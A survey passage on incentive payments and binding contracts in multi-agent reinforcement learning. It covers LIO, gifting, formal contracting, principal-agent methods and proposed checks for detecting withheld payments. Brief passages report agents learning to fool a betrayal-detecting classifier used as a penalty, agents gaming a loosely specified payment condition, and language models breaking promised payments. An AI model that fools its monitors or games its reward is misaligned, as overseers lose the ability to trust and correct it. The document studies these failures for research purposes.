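Yang and colleagues ran 5 seeds in Cleanup. Two LIO agents split the work, with one cleaning and the other harvesting, and came close to the total reward of a single central learner. But around episode 30,000, an agent that had been cleaning reliably stopped for a while. On a reward curve, this would look like a recipient responding to a missed payment.

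Yang and colleagues attribute it to exploration. All the agents keep trying random actions, and one may be paid for the wrong action and change its behaviour. A test of the harvester supports this explanation. At intervals during training, the researchers paired it with three scripted agents. One cleaned the river, one fired its cleaning beam but missed the waste, and one only moved about in the water. At episodes 30,000 and 35,000, the harvester still paid the successful cleaner significantly more than the one that missed, so it was apparently still rewarding good work.

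After episode 40,000, the harvester also paid the agent that missed. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had forgotten the difference because by then its real partner always cleaned successfully. So a payer can lose the link between payment and cooperation without paying less, and a log of total payments wouldn't show the change.

Scripted recipients are useful because their behaviour is fixed, so any change in the payments must come from the payer.

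### Runs that improve and then decline

Phan and colleagues compared gifting, LIO and agents without payments in three games, with 20 runs per method. They took the LIO results for the Prisoner's Dilemma from the original paper. Several of their results look like broken promises.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents ended in mutual defection whether they had zero-sum gifts, a replenishable gift budget or no gifts at all. Mutual defection gives a total of −4 per round, while random play would average −3. The set-up also made it hard for gifts to support cooperation, because an agent that chose to give had its move in the game picked at random and so could not deliberately cooperate and pay in the same round. These gifts failed to establish cooperation, but there is no sign in the result that a payer betrayed a recipient that had already learned to cooperate.

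The decline in 12-agent Harvest is more suggestive of broken promises. Under LIO and both kinds of gifting, total reward and the time the apples lasted first increased and then gradually fell. Phan and colleagues observe that the agents became more aggressive, using a beam that freezes others for 25 steps so that they could harvest alone. The agents might well have behaved this way if payments for restraint had stopped.

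However, agents without payments declined in the same way, so withholding isn't needed to explain the decline. The LIO payers also had little reason to withhold, since their training counted a payment at a thousandth of its value. Their payments may also have been too small to matter, because the cap was 0.25 per recipient and an apple was worth 1. With six agents on the same map, all these methods did about equally well. Competition for apples therefore explains the decline at least as well as broken promises do.

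In the two-player Coin Game, LIO's total reward rose above LOLA's and then fell back to a similar level. LOLA agents collected a larger share of coins in their own colour. Phan and colleagues conclude that one LIO agent was taking most of the coins and paying the other to stay away. If so, the payer was keeping its side of the bargain, and total reward fell because the payments kept the other agent away from the coins.

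Altmann and colleagues found that POLA-DiCE, a later opponent-shaping method, was also more cooperative than LIO in two-player Coin. Both comparisons are loose because the LOLA and POLA-DiCE figures come from earlier papers with their own training setups. Still, opponent shaping did much better in Coin than in the asymmetric Escape Room. In Coin, an agent can influence its opponent directly by taking or leaving coins, but in the Escape Room it must first learn to pay.

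### When the payment stays the same and the game changes

LIO's difficulty with rescaled rewards can look exactly like withholding. Altmann and colleagues trained agents for 4,000 rounds of ten episodes, again with 20 runs per method, while they changed the size of the game's rewards in one of four ways:

- a steady rise to five times the original size
- a decay to about 2% of it
- a jump to ten times the original size, followed by further steps up
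- a shrinking wave that brought the rewards close to zero three times.

LIO's cooperation fell significantly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two-player Coin and 12-agent Harvest, most of all under the wave, but it held steady under every change in four-player Coin. Agents without payments were unaffected because Altmann and colleagues rescaled all returns to a standard range before each update. This rescaling can't restore the balance between payments and the game's own rewards. If the game's rewards grow fivefold and the payment stays the same, the effect on the recipient is the same as an 80% cut in payment.

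A payer can make every payment it promised and still lose the recipient's cooperation. A builder can detect this by recording each payment as a multiple of what the recipient gives up by cooperating. In the Escape Room, that means dividing the payment by the penalty for pulling the lever.

### Experiments that intervene on the payments

Observing that payments and cooperation fall together cannot show which caused the other. An experimenter has to change the payments and see what happens.

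Phan and colleagues did this almost by accident, in a test of unreliable communication. They made each message fail with a fixed probability, and for LIO agents the messages are the payments. As the failure rate rose to 80%, LIO agents in four-player Coin cooperated less and their total reward fell below that of random play. At an 80% failure rate, only about 4% of payments arrive if sending and receiving fail independently. The share of coins that matched the collector's colour varied widely between runs at lower failure rates, but at 80% it was low and varied much less. This fits the idea that payments lead to cooperation in some runs when they usually arrive, but in almost none when they rarely do.

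The experimenters imposed the failures, so this is good evidence that missing payments damage cooperation, but not that payers choose to withhold them. The payments were also unreliable from the start, so no recipient had learned to rely on a payer that later stopped.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, came closer to a causal test. They noticed that groups trained with earlier incentive methods swung repeatedly between cooperation and defection, and they attributed this to free-riding among the payers. In Cleanup, every harvester benefits when somebody pays the cleaner, but each does better if another harvester pays. They call this a second-order social dilemma because it arises from the payments meant to solve the original dilemma.

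They derived the problem in a simpler one-step game, in which ten agents can contribute to a shared good, contribute and also punish defectors, defect, or stay out. Let k be the cost of punishing and θⱼ the probability that agent j defects. The gradient for contributing and punishing, minus the gradient for only contributing, is

−k Σⱼ θⱼ

where the sum runs over the other agents. This is negative whenever anyone might defect, so learning always favours leaving the punishment to others. In this game the pressure fades as defectors disappear. With payments for cooperation it would grow, as it does in Sun and colleagues' equations.

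As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose a training term that nudges each agent to reward and punish like agents that have recently behaved similarly. When one harvester pays the cleaner, the other harvesters move towards paying too. The researchers trained agents with and without this term in three-player Cleanup and recorded the average incentive each cleaner received per step. Both the incentives and the group's reward swung widely without the term, whereas cleaners trained with it kept receiving incentives and cooperation was stable.

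Apart from an image-processing layer shared with the policy, the term acts only on the part of the agent that sets incentives, so the improvement is strong evidence that unstable payments were causing the unstable cooperation. But the experiment used only five seeds, and payers bore only a tenth of what they gave. Also, a harvester that never paid had not broken a promise. The effect on the cleaner is the same as if it had, since payments the cleaner has learned to expect stop arriving, but the motive is to let someone else pay, which requires more than one payer.

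In most of the games in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), agents with enforced contracts earned more in total than agents that could only give voluntary gifts. The main exception was two-agent Harvest, where apples are plentiful and the dilemma is mild. But contracts also tie payments to specific actions and let agents agree on terms in advance. Either difference could raise total earnings even if no agent ever withheld a gift.

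*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) compares two kinds of contract in a three-player game where two players can win by giving each other chips. Agents learned to give less when contracts were enforced only by punishing those who broke them than when contracts were binding. The paper attributes this to agents sometimes breaking their contracts. This comparison varies enforcement more directly, but the agents promised actions in the game, not payments of reward.

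### Recent direct tests

Voluntary payments don't always collapse. In *History Matters* (2026), two agents alternated turns in which one could help the other, for 5,000 episodes of 20 steps. Without transfers, neither learned to help and both earned nothing. When they could transfer money, each learned to pay the other one unit on the other's turn, and both helped at every opportunity. The game returned 990 per episode, or 99 for each pair of turns. A one-unit payment was a tiny share of that, so neither agent had much to gain by withholding it. A harder test would raise the payment until it took up most of the payer's benefit.

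*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) measured broken promises directly, using language models that did not learn from the game. Two players moved across a board of coloured squares and could promise to pay for each other's later moves. On average, the six models failed to make 32% of the promised payments when they fell due, with a range from 1% to 94%. When the models could also agree contracts that the game carried out automatically, their joint reward rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

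This is the clearest comparison between promises that agents can and can't break. The models weren't learning, though, so it is not evidence about whether training settles. The count of missed payments also includes those by payers that had run out of chips. A model that broke more promises did not always do worse. LLaMA Scout failed to make 53% of its payments and GPT-4.1 only 23%, yet pairs of Scout models earned more in total than pairs of GPT-4.1 models.

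No experiment with learning agents isolates withholding from start to finish, by showing a recipient learn to rely on payments, a payer choose to cut them, and cooperation fail for that reason alone. The evidence covers separate parts of this sequence. In Chelărescu's modified Escape Room, a payer stopped paying a recipient that went on working. Phan and colleagues' experiments with communication failures show that missing payments reduce cooperation, and Dong and colleagues show that steadier payments make cooperation more stable. The failed seeds of the give-reward and LOLA agents and the decline in Harvest could be due to withholding, but other causes are at least as plausible.

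### Scoring betrayal during training

*A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (Pittaras, 2022) tracked a measure of betrayal throughout a training run. The experiment involved false messages, not withheld payments, but parts of its method apply to both.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each searched for food in a small world that only the other could see, so each depended on the other's directions. Bob always told the truth. Alice was free to learn, and food that Bob failed to find might appear later in Alice's world. A message counted as betrayal if it pointed to a square with no food. Over 100,000 steps, Alice's betrayal score and reward both rose, and Alice's reward overtook Bob's.

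Hungry agents in this game send garbled messages, so an honest agent can mislead its partner by accident. Pittaras therefore scored Alice's message before it was garbled. A payer that explores will sometimes miss a payment at random, so the equivalent for payments is to record the payer's probability of paying as well as what it paid.

Bob's reward also rose during training, presumably because Alice was learning to communicate at all, but it rose more slowly. A recipient's returns can therefore improve even while promises made to it are being broken.

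Pittaras then trained a classifier to recognise betrayal from 33 features of the agents' behaviour, such as their hunger, rewards and messages. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 68%, compared with 49% for chance-based guessing. When the classifier's output became a penalty in Alice's training, betrayal scores dropped almost to zero, apparently because agents had learned to fool the classifier. Builders who want a reliable measure of withholding should therefore keep it out of the payer's reward.

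### Telling the causes apart

The table below proposes how to distinguish withholding from the other explanations. "Price" means the average payment per cooperative act.

| Possible cause | What happens to the price | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | It falls while the recipient is still cooperating | Cooperation survives when the payment rule is fixed |
| Sampling noise | It fluctuates around a steady level | The swings shrink when each update uses more episodes |
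| Exploration | The payer's intended price is steady | Lapses are brief and become rarer as random actions decrease |
| Delayed credit | It never rises far enough to start cooperation | A payer that learns over longer periods begins to pay |
| Reward scale | It is steady, but covers less of the recipient's cost | Scaling the payments with the game restores cooperation |
| Ordinary non-stationarity (other agents' policies keep changing) | It is steady, or nobody is paying | Agents without payments decline in the same way |

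More than one cause can operate in the same run. For example, exploration may interrupt cooperation for a few episodes, and the payer may learn from those episodes that it can save money by not paying.

### Proposed checks

These checks are proposals. They build on the experiments above, but they are untested as a set.

The first thing to log is the price, meaning the payment per cooperative act. Total payments are a poor substitute because they fall whenever the recipient cooperates less. If a payer gives 2 per lever pull and the number of pulls drops from 100 to 50, total payments halve even though the payer has kept every promise. In games like Cleanup, where cooperation is harder to define, researchers can test the payer at intervals with scripted recipients.

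The order in which the price and cooperation fall can help show what started a decline. If cooperation drops first, withholding is unlikely to have started it. A price cut that comes first doesn't establish that withholding did, because earlier changes in cooperation may have caused the cut. In the cycle calculated earlier from Sun and colleagues' equations, payment and cooperation affect each other, so the payment peaks 35 updates before cooperation does, and cooperation peaks 35 updates before the payment reaches its lowest point. A fall in price is also harmless if cooperation no longer depends on it. In the Stag Hunt of *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, for example, agents stopped giving and went on hunting together.

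Freezing the payer gives stronger evidence. Save all the agents at a point where cooperation is steady, and continue training from there in two copies:

1. In the first copy, every agent goes on learning as before.
2. In the second, the payment rule stays as it was at the saved point, while the payer's moves and the recipient's policy go on learning.

If cooperation collapses only in the first copy, changes in the payment rule caused the collapse. If it collapses in both, the builder should look for another cause. The test is easy with LIO because its incentive function is separate. With a give-reward action, the environment would have to make the agent's payments at the rate recorded at the saved point. However, a frozen payer can't raise its payments when the recipient's costs go up, so cooperation in the second copy could collapse for that reason.

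Automatic payment tests the same idea from the beginning of training. After each cooperative act, the environment deducts the promised amount from the payer and transfers it to the agent that cooperated. A useful third set of runs would have the environment always pay the average amount that the voluntary payer gave. If the agents cooperate in these runs, the problem was that the voluntary payer paid irregularly. If they cooperate only when the environment pays the full promised amount, the problem was that the voluntary payer paid too little.

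In a run with steady cooperation, a builder can also deliberately block all payments for a fixed number of episodes and count how many pass before the recipient stops cooperating. This measures the learning lag, which the builder needs to work out whether the payer gains by withholding. Restoring the payments then shows whether cooperation returns and how long that takes.

Finally, plots should show every seed as well as the mean, because a gradual decline in the mean can come from a gradual decline in every run or from sudden collapses in more and more of them. The mean can also hide cycles. In the same worked example, cooperation swings between 0 and 0.8. If 20 seeds were at random points in that cycle, their mean would stay near 0.4 and typically vary by only about 0.06, as if the method had settled at a mediocre level.

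The number of seeds also matters. If cooperation collapses in one run out of five on average, there is a 33% chance that five seeds will show no collapse. With 20 seeds, that chance is about 1%.

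## Making the payment binding

A builder who doesn't want to rely on the payer's goodwill can make the payment automatic. In the Escape Room, the environment could deduct 2 from the reward of the agent at the door whenever the other agent pulls the lever. Formal contracting, proposed by Christoffersen and colleagues, generalizes this approach. No agent can then withhold a payment, but the agents still have to agree on a good rule, and something has to be able to enforce it.

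### From proposal to automatic transfer

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, a preprint of the same work, adds a short negotiation to the start of the game:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from a set that the designer has defined, called the contract space.
2. Every other agent accepts or rejects it.
3. If all of them accept, the environment applies the contract's transfers to their rewards as they play. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game.

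The contract's transfers are zero-sum, so they move reward between agents without creating any. In an action market, by contrast, the environment enforces one trade at a time and the payer can stop making offers.

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate the method with a Prisoner's Dilemma contract under which any agent that defects pays the other 1.5. The original rewards are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
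|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

With the contract in force, they become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

If both agents defect, their payments cancel. Cooperating now earns an agent 0.5 more than defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual cooperation, in which neither agent pays anything.

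These are the same rewards the agents would get if each paid the other 1.5 for cooperating. Voluntary gifts don't change a game's equilibria, and the contract's only advantage over them is that neither agent can change the arrangement later.

Fixing the transfer also stops the cycling that Sun and colleagues' equations produce, because the payer can no longer cut the payment once its partner cooperates reliably. In the earlier worked example, the probability of cooperating rose by 0.2 per update for each unit of advantage that cooperating had over defecting. Under this contract the advantage is always 0.5, so the probability rises by 0.1 per update, reaches 1 after ten updates and stays there.

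### Why every equilibrium is efficient

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the contract space is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts is socially optimal, meaning that it maximizes the agents' total return. This is much stronger than showing that a good equilibrium exists, because repeated games often have both good and bad equilibria.

In the proof, the proposer keeps whatever return the other agents don't need to accept the contract. Let W be the highest total return the agents could achieve, and let Vᵢ be the return agent i would get without a contract, which is the same whichever proposal it refused.

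1. The proposer can write a contract that fines any agent for departing from the policies that achieve W. The fine goes to the other agents and is larger than anything an agent could gain by departing, so all of them do best to follow those policies.
2. The same contract can shift reward between the agents so that each one apart from the proposer gets slightly more than its Vᵢ.
3. Those agents then do better to accept. They might threaten to refuse in the hope of a larger share, but subgame perfection rules out such empty threats.
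4. The proposer gets the rest, which is almost W minus the sum of the others' Vᵢ. In an equilibrium with a total below W, the others would still be getting at least Vᵢ each, because they can refuse. The proposer would therefore be getting less than this contract offers and would switch to it.

When three or more agents answer at once in the third step, each may reject a good contract simply because it expects another agent to veto it. Asking them in turn avoids this.

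The theorem assumes that the agents fully observe the state of the game and that any departure from the agreed policies is detectable. The fines in the first step depend on this detection. Suppose two agents are both meant to clean the river in Cleanup, but the environment records only how much waste is left. A contract could not single out the agent that stopped cleaning for a fine, and it could not fine both agents, because with zero-sum transfers one agent's fine has to go to the other.

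The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds a weaker result that also holds when agents see only part of the state. Richer contract spaces lead to higher total reward, though not necessarily the highest possible. A richer space gives the proposer more ways to raise the total and compensate the others, but it also gives the agents more contracts to explore. Haupt and colleagues therefore describe the choice of contract space as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation, with the incentive problem already solved.

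### The proposer's share

The theorem guarantees an efficient outcome but not a fair one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents get −2 without a contract. A proposer could add a clause to the contract above requiring the other agent to pay the proposer 0.9 in every round, whatever happens. Both would still cooperate. The other agent would accept because it would get −1.9, which is better than −2. The proposer would get −0.1, taking 1.9 of the 2 points that cooperation adds to the pair's total.

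Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge both limits, the single proposer and the possible unfairness. A designer could let the agents take turns as proposer, which would give each an average of −1 in this example. The designer could also leave unconditional payments out of the contract space. If the proposer can choose only the size of the fine for defecting, both agents get −1 under any fine large enough to deter defection. However, the proof relies on shifting reward freely between agents, so in less symmetric games this restriction may rule out the contracts that achieve the highest total reward.

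### Binding offers that need no consent

Binding promises can still lead to an inefficient outcome if each agent can make them without the others' agreement. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied players who make binding offers to pay one another before a game begins, with payments that can depend on what everyone does. They showed that inefficiency can happen even when the players have complete information and contracts cost nothing to make.

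The Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −2.5 from the discussion of unequal agents shows how this can happen. Its other rewards are the standard ones. Suppose agents A and B make offers that lead both to cooperate. Their rewards then total −2, so at least one of them, say A, gets −1 or less. A could replace its offer with a promise to return anything B pays it and to pay B 0.6 for cooperating.

- B's offer no longer has any effect on A, so A does better to defect.
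- Against a defector, B gets −2.5 + 0.6 = −1.9 by cooperating and −2 by defecting, so B cooperates.
- A ends with 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which is more than it had before.

One of the two agents would gain by making this change, whatever they both offered at first. So mutual cooperation can't be an equilibrium outcome, even though both agents would keep all their promises.

With the standard S = −3, the change would not be worthwhile. A would have to pay B more than 1 to cooperate while A defects, which would leave A with less than −1. By the same calculation, the change defeats cooperation whenever T + S is greater than R + P. So binding one-sided offers fail in some Prisoner's Dilemmas but not all. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) cite an earlier result by Ziss with the same qualification, that the efficient outcome is not an equilibrium in "certain" Prisoner's Dilemmas.

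Formal contracting avoids the problem because A cannot change the transfers alone. A could still propose a contract under which it defects and pays B to cooperate, but the pair's total payoff would then be only −2.5. Because the proposer keeps most of the gain, A does better by proposing mutual cooperation.

A designer who cannot require consent could instead let agents offer payments only for what the recipient does. A can cancel B's payment only by making a promise that depends on A's own action, so this restriction prevents the cancellation, and mutual cooperation can again be an equilibrium.

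### Teaching agents to use contracts

The theorem applies to agents that can already work out how everyone would behave under any contract. Agents trained from scratch have to discover this, and the veto makes it harder. If eight agents start by accepting or rejecting at random with equal probability, all seven who answer the proposer accept in only one episode in 128 on average. The agents therefore rarely experience a contract.

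The agents also learn very little from the rewards in those episodes. Two agents that choose their moves at random in the Prisoner's Dilemma get −1.5 each on average, with or without the contract that fines defectors 1.5. The contract becomes valuable only after the agents have learned to cooperate under it, and they can't learn that if they keep rejecting it.

Christoffersen and colleagues' remedy, Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning (MOCA), trains agents in two stages. In the first, the training program imposes randomly drawn contracts on the agents. Each policy observes the current contract as well as the state of the game, so the agent learns how to act under every contract in the space. In the second stage, these policies stay fixed while the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept. Because the agents have already learned to act under each contract, they can judge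 it by the return it brings.

The method takes its name from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one policy learns to serve many reward functions. Here, each contract amounts to a different reward function. The method also deals with the learning lag, because a recipient that has practised under both generous and stingy contracts can change its behaviour as soon as it sees a stingy one, rather than after hundreds of unpaid episodes.

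Random sampling works best when the contract space is small. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) describes the contract spaces in these experiments as hand-crafted to balance generality against tractability. In Cleanup, for example, the other agents split a payment to an agent for each piece of waste it removes, so the proposer chooses only the size of the payment. In Harvest, an agent that takes an apple from a sparse patch compensates the others. A few hundred samples closely cover the range of one such number. A contract with ten numbers, each at ten possible levels, would have ten billion versions.

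Christoffersen and colleagues tested the method with two, four and eight agents. The games included the Prisoner's Dilemma and other single-move dilemmas, Cleanup, Harvest, and a traffic game in which cars can make way for an ambulance. They compared agents with contracts to selfish agents trained separately, agents that could give voluntary gifts, and a single central controller trained to maximise total reward. Except in the mild two-agent version of Harvest, agents with contracts generally earned more in total than the selfish agents or the gift-givers.

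The central controller is a useful benchmark for what the agents could achieve together, but it isn't a strict upper limit, because it also has to learn and must coordinate all the agents' actions at once. Eight agents with eight actions each have almost 17 million possible combinations at every step.

The paper plots these results without giving the numbers, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to determine. It also gives the length of training in the dynamic games as 10 million steps in one place and 5 million in another. The code is publicly available as the Algorithmic Alignment Lab's *Formal Contracts for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

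### How large the transfer must be

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, any fine above 1 for defecting makes cooperation the better choice. If the fine were 0.5, the environment would still enforce it, but both agents would defect anyway, because defecting against a cooperator would give −0.5, compared with −1 for cooperating.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest transfer that resolves a dilemma. In their scheme, agents commit before the game to hand over fixed proportions of their future rewards, instead of paying for particular actions. These shares encourage cooperation in the same way as those in the shareholder market. Willis and colleagues define two measures of how much the agents have to share:

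- The symmetrical self-interest level covers the case where all agents exchange the same proportion of their rewards.
- The general self-interest level allows any pattern of transfers between agents. It is the largest proportion of their own rewards that agents can keep while a socially optimal choice remains a dominant strategy for each of them, meaning the best choice whatever the others do.

The symmetrical version is easy to work out for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and receives 1 − s of the other's. Against a cooperator, cooperating gives −1 and defecting gives −3(1 − s). Against a defector, cooperating gives −3s and defecting gives −2. Cooperation is at least as good in both cases if

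s ≤ 2/3

Each agent therefore has to hand over at least a third of its reward. When both cooperate, the two transfers cancel, as the fixed payments did.

A proportion, unlike a fixed amount, doesn't need adjusting when rewards are rescaled. If every reward in the game triples, a fixed fine for defecting has to triple too, but a proportion of one third is still enough. Rescaling of this kind weakened LIO's payments in Altmann and colleagues' experiments.

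The required share can change a great deal with the number of agents. Willis and colleagues find that some games are no harder to resolve with more participants, while in others the agents may have to share almost everything. A simple public-goods game shows both patterns. Suppose each of n agents can contribute 1, which creates a total benefit of m that all n share equally. An agent that contributes loses 1 and gets m/n back. If each agent keeps s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others, contributing changes its final reward by

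s(m/n − 1) + (1 − s)(m/n) = m/n − s

so contributing is worthwhile only if s is at most m/n. If m is always 2, four agents can each keep half of their rewards, but 20 agents can keep only a tenth. If the benefit grows with the group so that every agent always gets 0.5 from each contribution, the agents can keep half however many of them there are.

Willis and colleagues' scheme needs only one agreement, made before the game. They argue that contracts for individual actions are burdensome because an agent may have to set a payment for every combination of actions in every state. But a share of the payer's reward is less precise. It pays the recipient even when the payer does well for reasons unrelated to the recipient's help, and the payment for any one helpful act may be small. A payer that can hide some of its reward from the enforcer also has a new way to cheat.

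### Holding the payment until the work is done

An enforcer also has to decide when the payment reaches the recipient. A third party can protect both sides by taking the money when the agents agree and releasing it once the recipient has done its part.

Kölle and colleagues' scheduler similarly delays payments by recording promises and settling them when a job finishes. The payer can't cancel the debt in the meantime. But recording a debt doesn't set money aside, so a designer still has to make sure the payer will be able to pay.

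Delay also makes a payment worth less to a learning agent, even though the amount recorded stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.99, a payment of 2 that arrives k steps later is worth 2 × 0.99ᵏ to the recipient when it acts. In the Escape Room, the recipient loses 1 by pulling the lever. In a longer version of the game, pulling would therefore stop being worthwhile if the environment held the payment for more than 68 steps, even if the payment was certain to arrive.

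The payment must also arrive before the recipient's episode ends, or the recipient will learn as if its work had gone unpaid. If a long delay is necessary, the designer can add the payment to the recipient's training reward as soon as the enforcer has secured the money, and transfer the money later.

### Letting one side set the contracts

In many applications, one party naturally sets the terms. Economists call this party the principal and the party that does the work the agent. In the framework of Ivanov and colleagues, the principal pays the agent to influence its behaviour in a game with changing states. The two repeat the same exchange at every step:

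1. The principal observes the state and offers a contract, which lists a payment for each possible outcome.
2. The agent observes the state and the contract, and chooses an action.
3. The action leads to an outcome, sometimes at random. The principal pays the amount listed for that outcome, and the game moves to the next state.

The principal sees the outcome but not the action. Under limited liability, payments can't be negative, so the principal can't fine the agent.

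Ivanov and colleagues give an example in which the agent can choose a costly action or a free one. The costly action costs it 0.8 and produces a good outcome with probability 0.9. The free action produces the good outcome with probability 0.1. A good outcome is worth 14/9, or about 1.56, to the principal. If the principal pays b for it, then at the last step the agent is willing to take the costly action if

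0.9b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1b

which means b must be at least 1. By paying exactly 1, the principal gets an average of 0.5, compared with about 0.16 if it pays nothing. The agent's average gain is 0.1.

This arrangement is fragile when the principal has to learn the right payment. At a payment of 0.99, the agent prefers the free action and the principal's average falls to about 0.06. Ivanov and colleagues propose "nudging", a small extra payment that keeps the agent on the intended action despite errors in the principal's estimates. In this example, a payment of 1.05 would give the principal about 0.46, a small loss for the added safety. Their experiments on randomly generated games came close to the equilibrium even without nudging.

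To find the equilibrium, Ivanov and colleagues work out the agent's best response to the principal's current contracts, then the principal's best contracts given that response, and repeat. In a game of T steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. The last step settles first because nothing comes after it, and each further round can then settle one earlier step.

The principal chooses a new contract at every step, so it can offer less next time. But it can't exploit a recipient's habits as easily as the buyers in an action market could, because the agent sees the new contract before it acts. An agent that has learned to respond to low offers will stop doing the costly work, so the agent's training should include low and zero offers.

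Ivanov and colleagues then apply the method to a version of the Coin Game with two agents, where a coin of an agent's own colour is worth five times as much to it as one of the other colour. An outside principal tries to raise the agents' total reward while paying as little as possible. It learned where payments would help, and achieved significantly more with the same budget than a simpler hand-coded scheme inspired by Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts. This shows the value of well-aimed payments, but because the money comes from outside the group, the experiment doesn't test whether the two agents would have agreed to fund them.

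### When both sides are learning

Ivanov and colleagues first train the principal with access to the agent's own learning problem, then test it against an agent whose workings it can't see. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) later lets both sides learn throughout. The principal first estimates which payments will get the agent to take each action, then uses those payments to steer it. If the agent explores enough and learns reasonably well, the average shortfall from the best possible total reward shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows.

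However, a principal that considers only its own reward can do great damage. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) placed a principal in a Coin Game with two agents of different ability. At every step, the principal offered both agents the same share of the rewards they collected and kept the rest. The agents incurred a penalty for moving, so collecting coins was worthwhile only if their share was large enough. The principal learned much more slowly than the agents, so they had time to respond before the contracts changed.

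| Principal | Total reward | Reward of the poorest party |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6 | 18.0 |
| Maximises its own reward | 3.4 | −0.2 |
| Also penalised for unequal rewards | 45.5 | 14.7 |

The selfish principal almost destroyed the value it was trying to capture. The cause was bad contracts rather than broken promises, since all payments were automatic. The agents had no way to reject the contracts and go back to playing without a principal. Formal contracting would have let each agent do so, which is another reason for the veto.

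The penalty for inequality restored the total reward but hardly raised it above what the agents earned alone. Rewards were almost equal across all three parties, so the principal received about a third. A contract with a fixed share also reached a total of 45.5, so the results from Tłuczek and colleagues are stronger evidence that a learning principal can be made fair than that the agents in this game need one.

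Another way to protect the agents is to search only for contracts they would accept. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) did this in Cleanup. The group started with five harvesters, and the principal could recruit up to five cleaners and pay them from a tax on the harvest. Each cleaner had to expect a return of at least zero, and each harvester at least as much as it got before. Testing a contract meant training all the agents under it, which takes a lot of computation, so the search used a statistical model of earlier results to choose which contracts to try next and needed only 20 tests per run.

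The best contract recruited all five cleaners with a tax of 4%. The harvesters' average return rose from 30.27 to 49.96, while the cleaners got 0.28 each. Everyone had a reason to take part, but almost all of the gain went to the harvesters. A minimum return of zero guarantees that the recipients don't lose by cooperating. A designer who wants them to get a substantial share of the gain has to set the minimum higher.

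### What the enforcer has to do

All these methods assume an enforcer. In a simulation, the environment can change any agent's reward, so enforcing a payment takes no effort. Willis and colleagues explicitly leave open how agents would commit to their transfers in practice. They mention legal contracts and reputational pressure, but only legal contracts make a payment binding in the sense used here.

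If the agents belong to separate companies, an enforcer could transfer money between the companies but normally could not change the rewards they use in training. Each company would have to include the money it pays and receives in its own agent's reward. If a company left out its payments, the enforcer would still transfer the money, but the company's agent would learn as though the payments were free. The agent might then agree to contracts that cost the company more than they brought in.

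The enforcer also has to establish whether the condition for payment has been met. A simulation records every piece of waste that an agent removes from a river, but a real river has no such automatic record. In *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025), whoever writes a contract must also create the evidence that would prove a breach. A builder should therefore choose conditions that the enforcer can check reliably, even if they only roughly measure the behaviour that matters.

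A binding contract is risky when its payment condition only roughly matches the behavior the payer wants. Suppose a Cleanup contract pays an agent for firing its cleaning beam, because that is easy to observe. The agent can then collect payments by standing still and firing at nothing. A payer free to stop would eventually learn that these payments bring no apples, but a binding contract forces it to keep paying, so it loses more.

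A designer also cannot foresee every way a contract might go wrong. AEI's *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract* explains that a complete contract would specify both parties' rights and duties in every possible future state, and that strictly speaking no contract does. Giving each contract a fixed term, after which it needs everyone's consent again, limits the damage from a bad one. The payer can refuse to renew when the term ends, but the recipient learns of the refusal before it does any more work. The term should be long enough to cover work already under way, because if the contract expires between the recipient's action and the payment, the payer can again withhold the payment.

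## Binding the agents' actions instead of their payments

An enforcer that can guarantee a payment can sometimes guarantee actions instead. For example, two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma could agree to cooperate, and the environment could then carry out both moves. Neither agent would owe the other a payment that it could withhold.

Binding actions is the better choice when agents can't transfer reward. *Pay to change lanes* (2019) models automated cars that pay each other to give way, and it needs a separate model for a car that meets another unwilling to transact. Binding actions also helps when reward is worth different amounts to different agents. For side payments, *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) assumes that players can express outcomes in dollars and value the dollars the same way. Suppose instead that each unit the payer gives up in the Escape Room is worth only 0.05 to the recipient.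 To cover the recipient's penalty of 1, the payer would have to give up 20, twice what it gains from the open door. A plan of action needs no exchange rate, because each agent compares the plan only with its own alternative.

### Commitments that depend on each other

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one agent binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, the other still does better by defecting. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome the dilemma. If agent A is bound to cooperate when B does and to defect otherwise, B gets −1 by cooperating and −2 by defecting.

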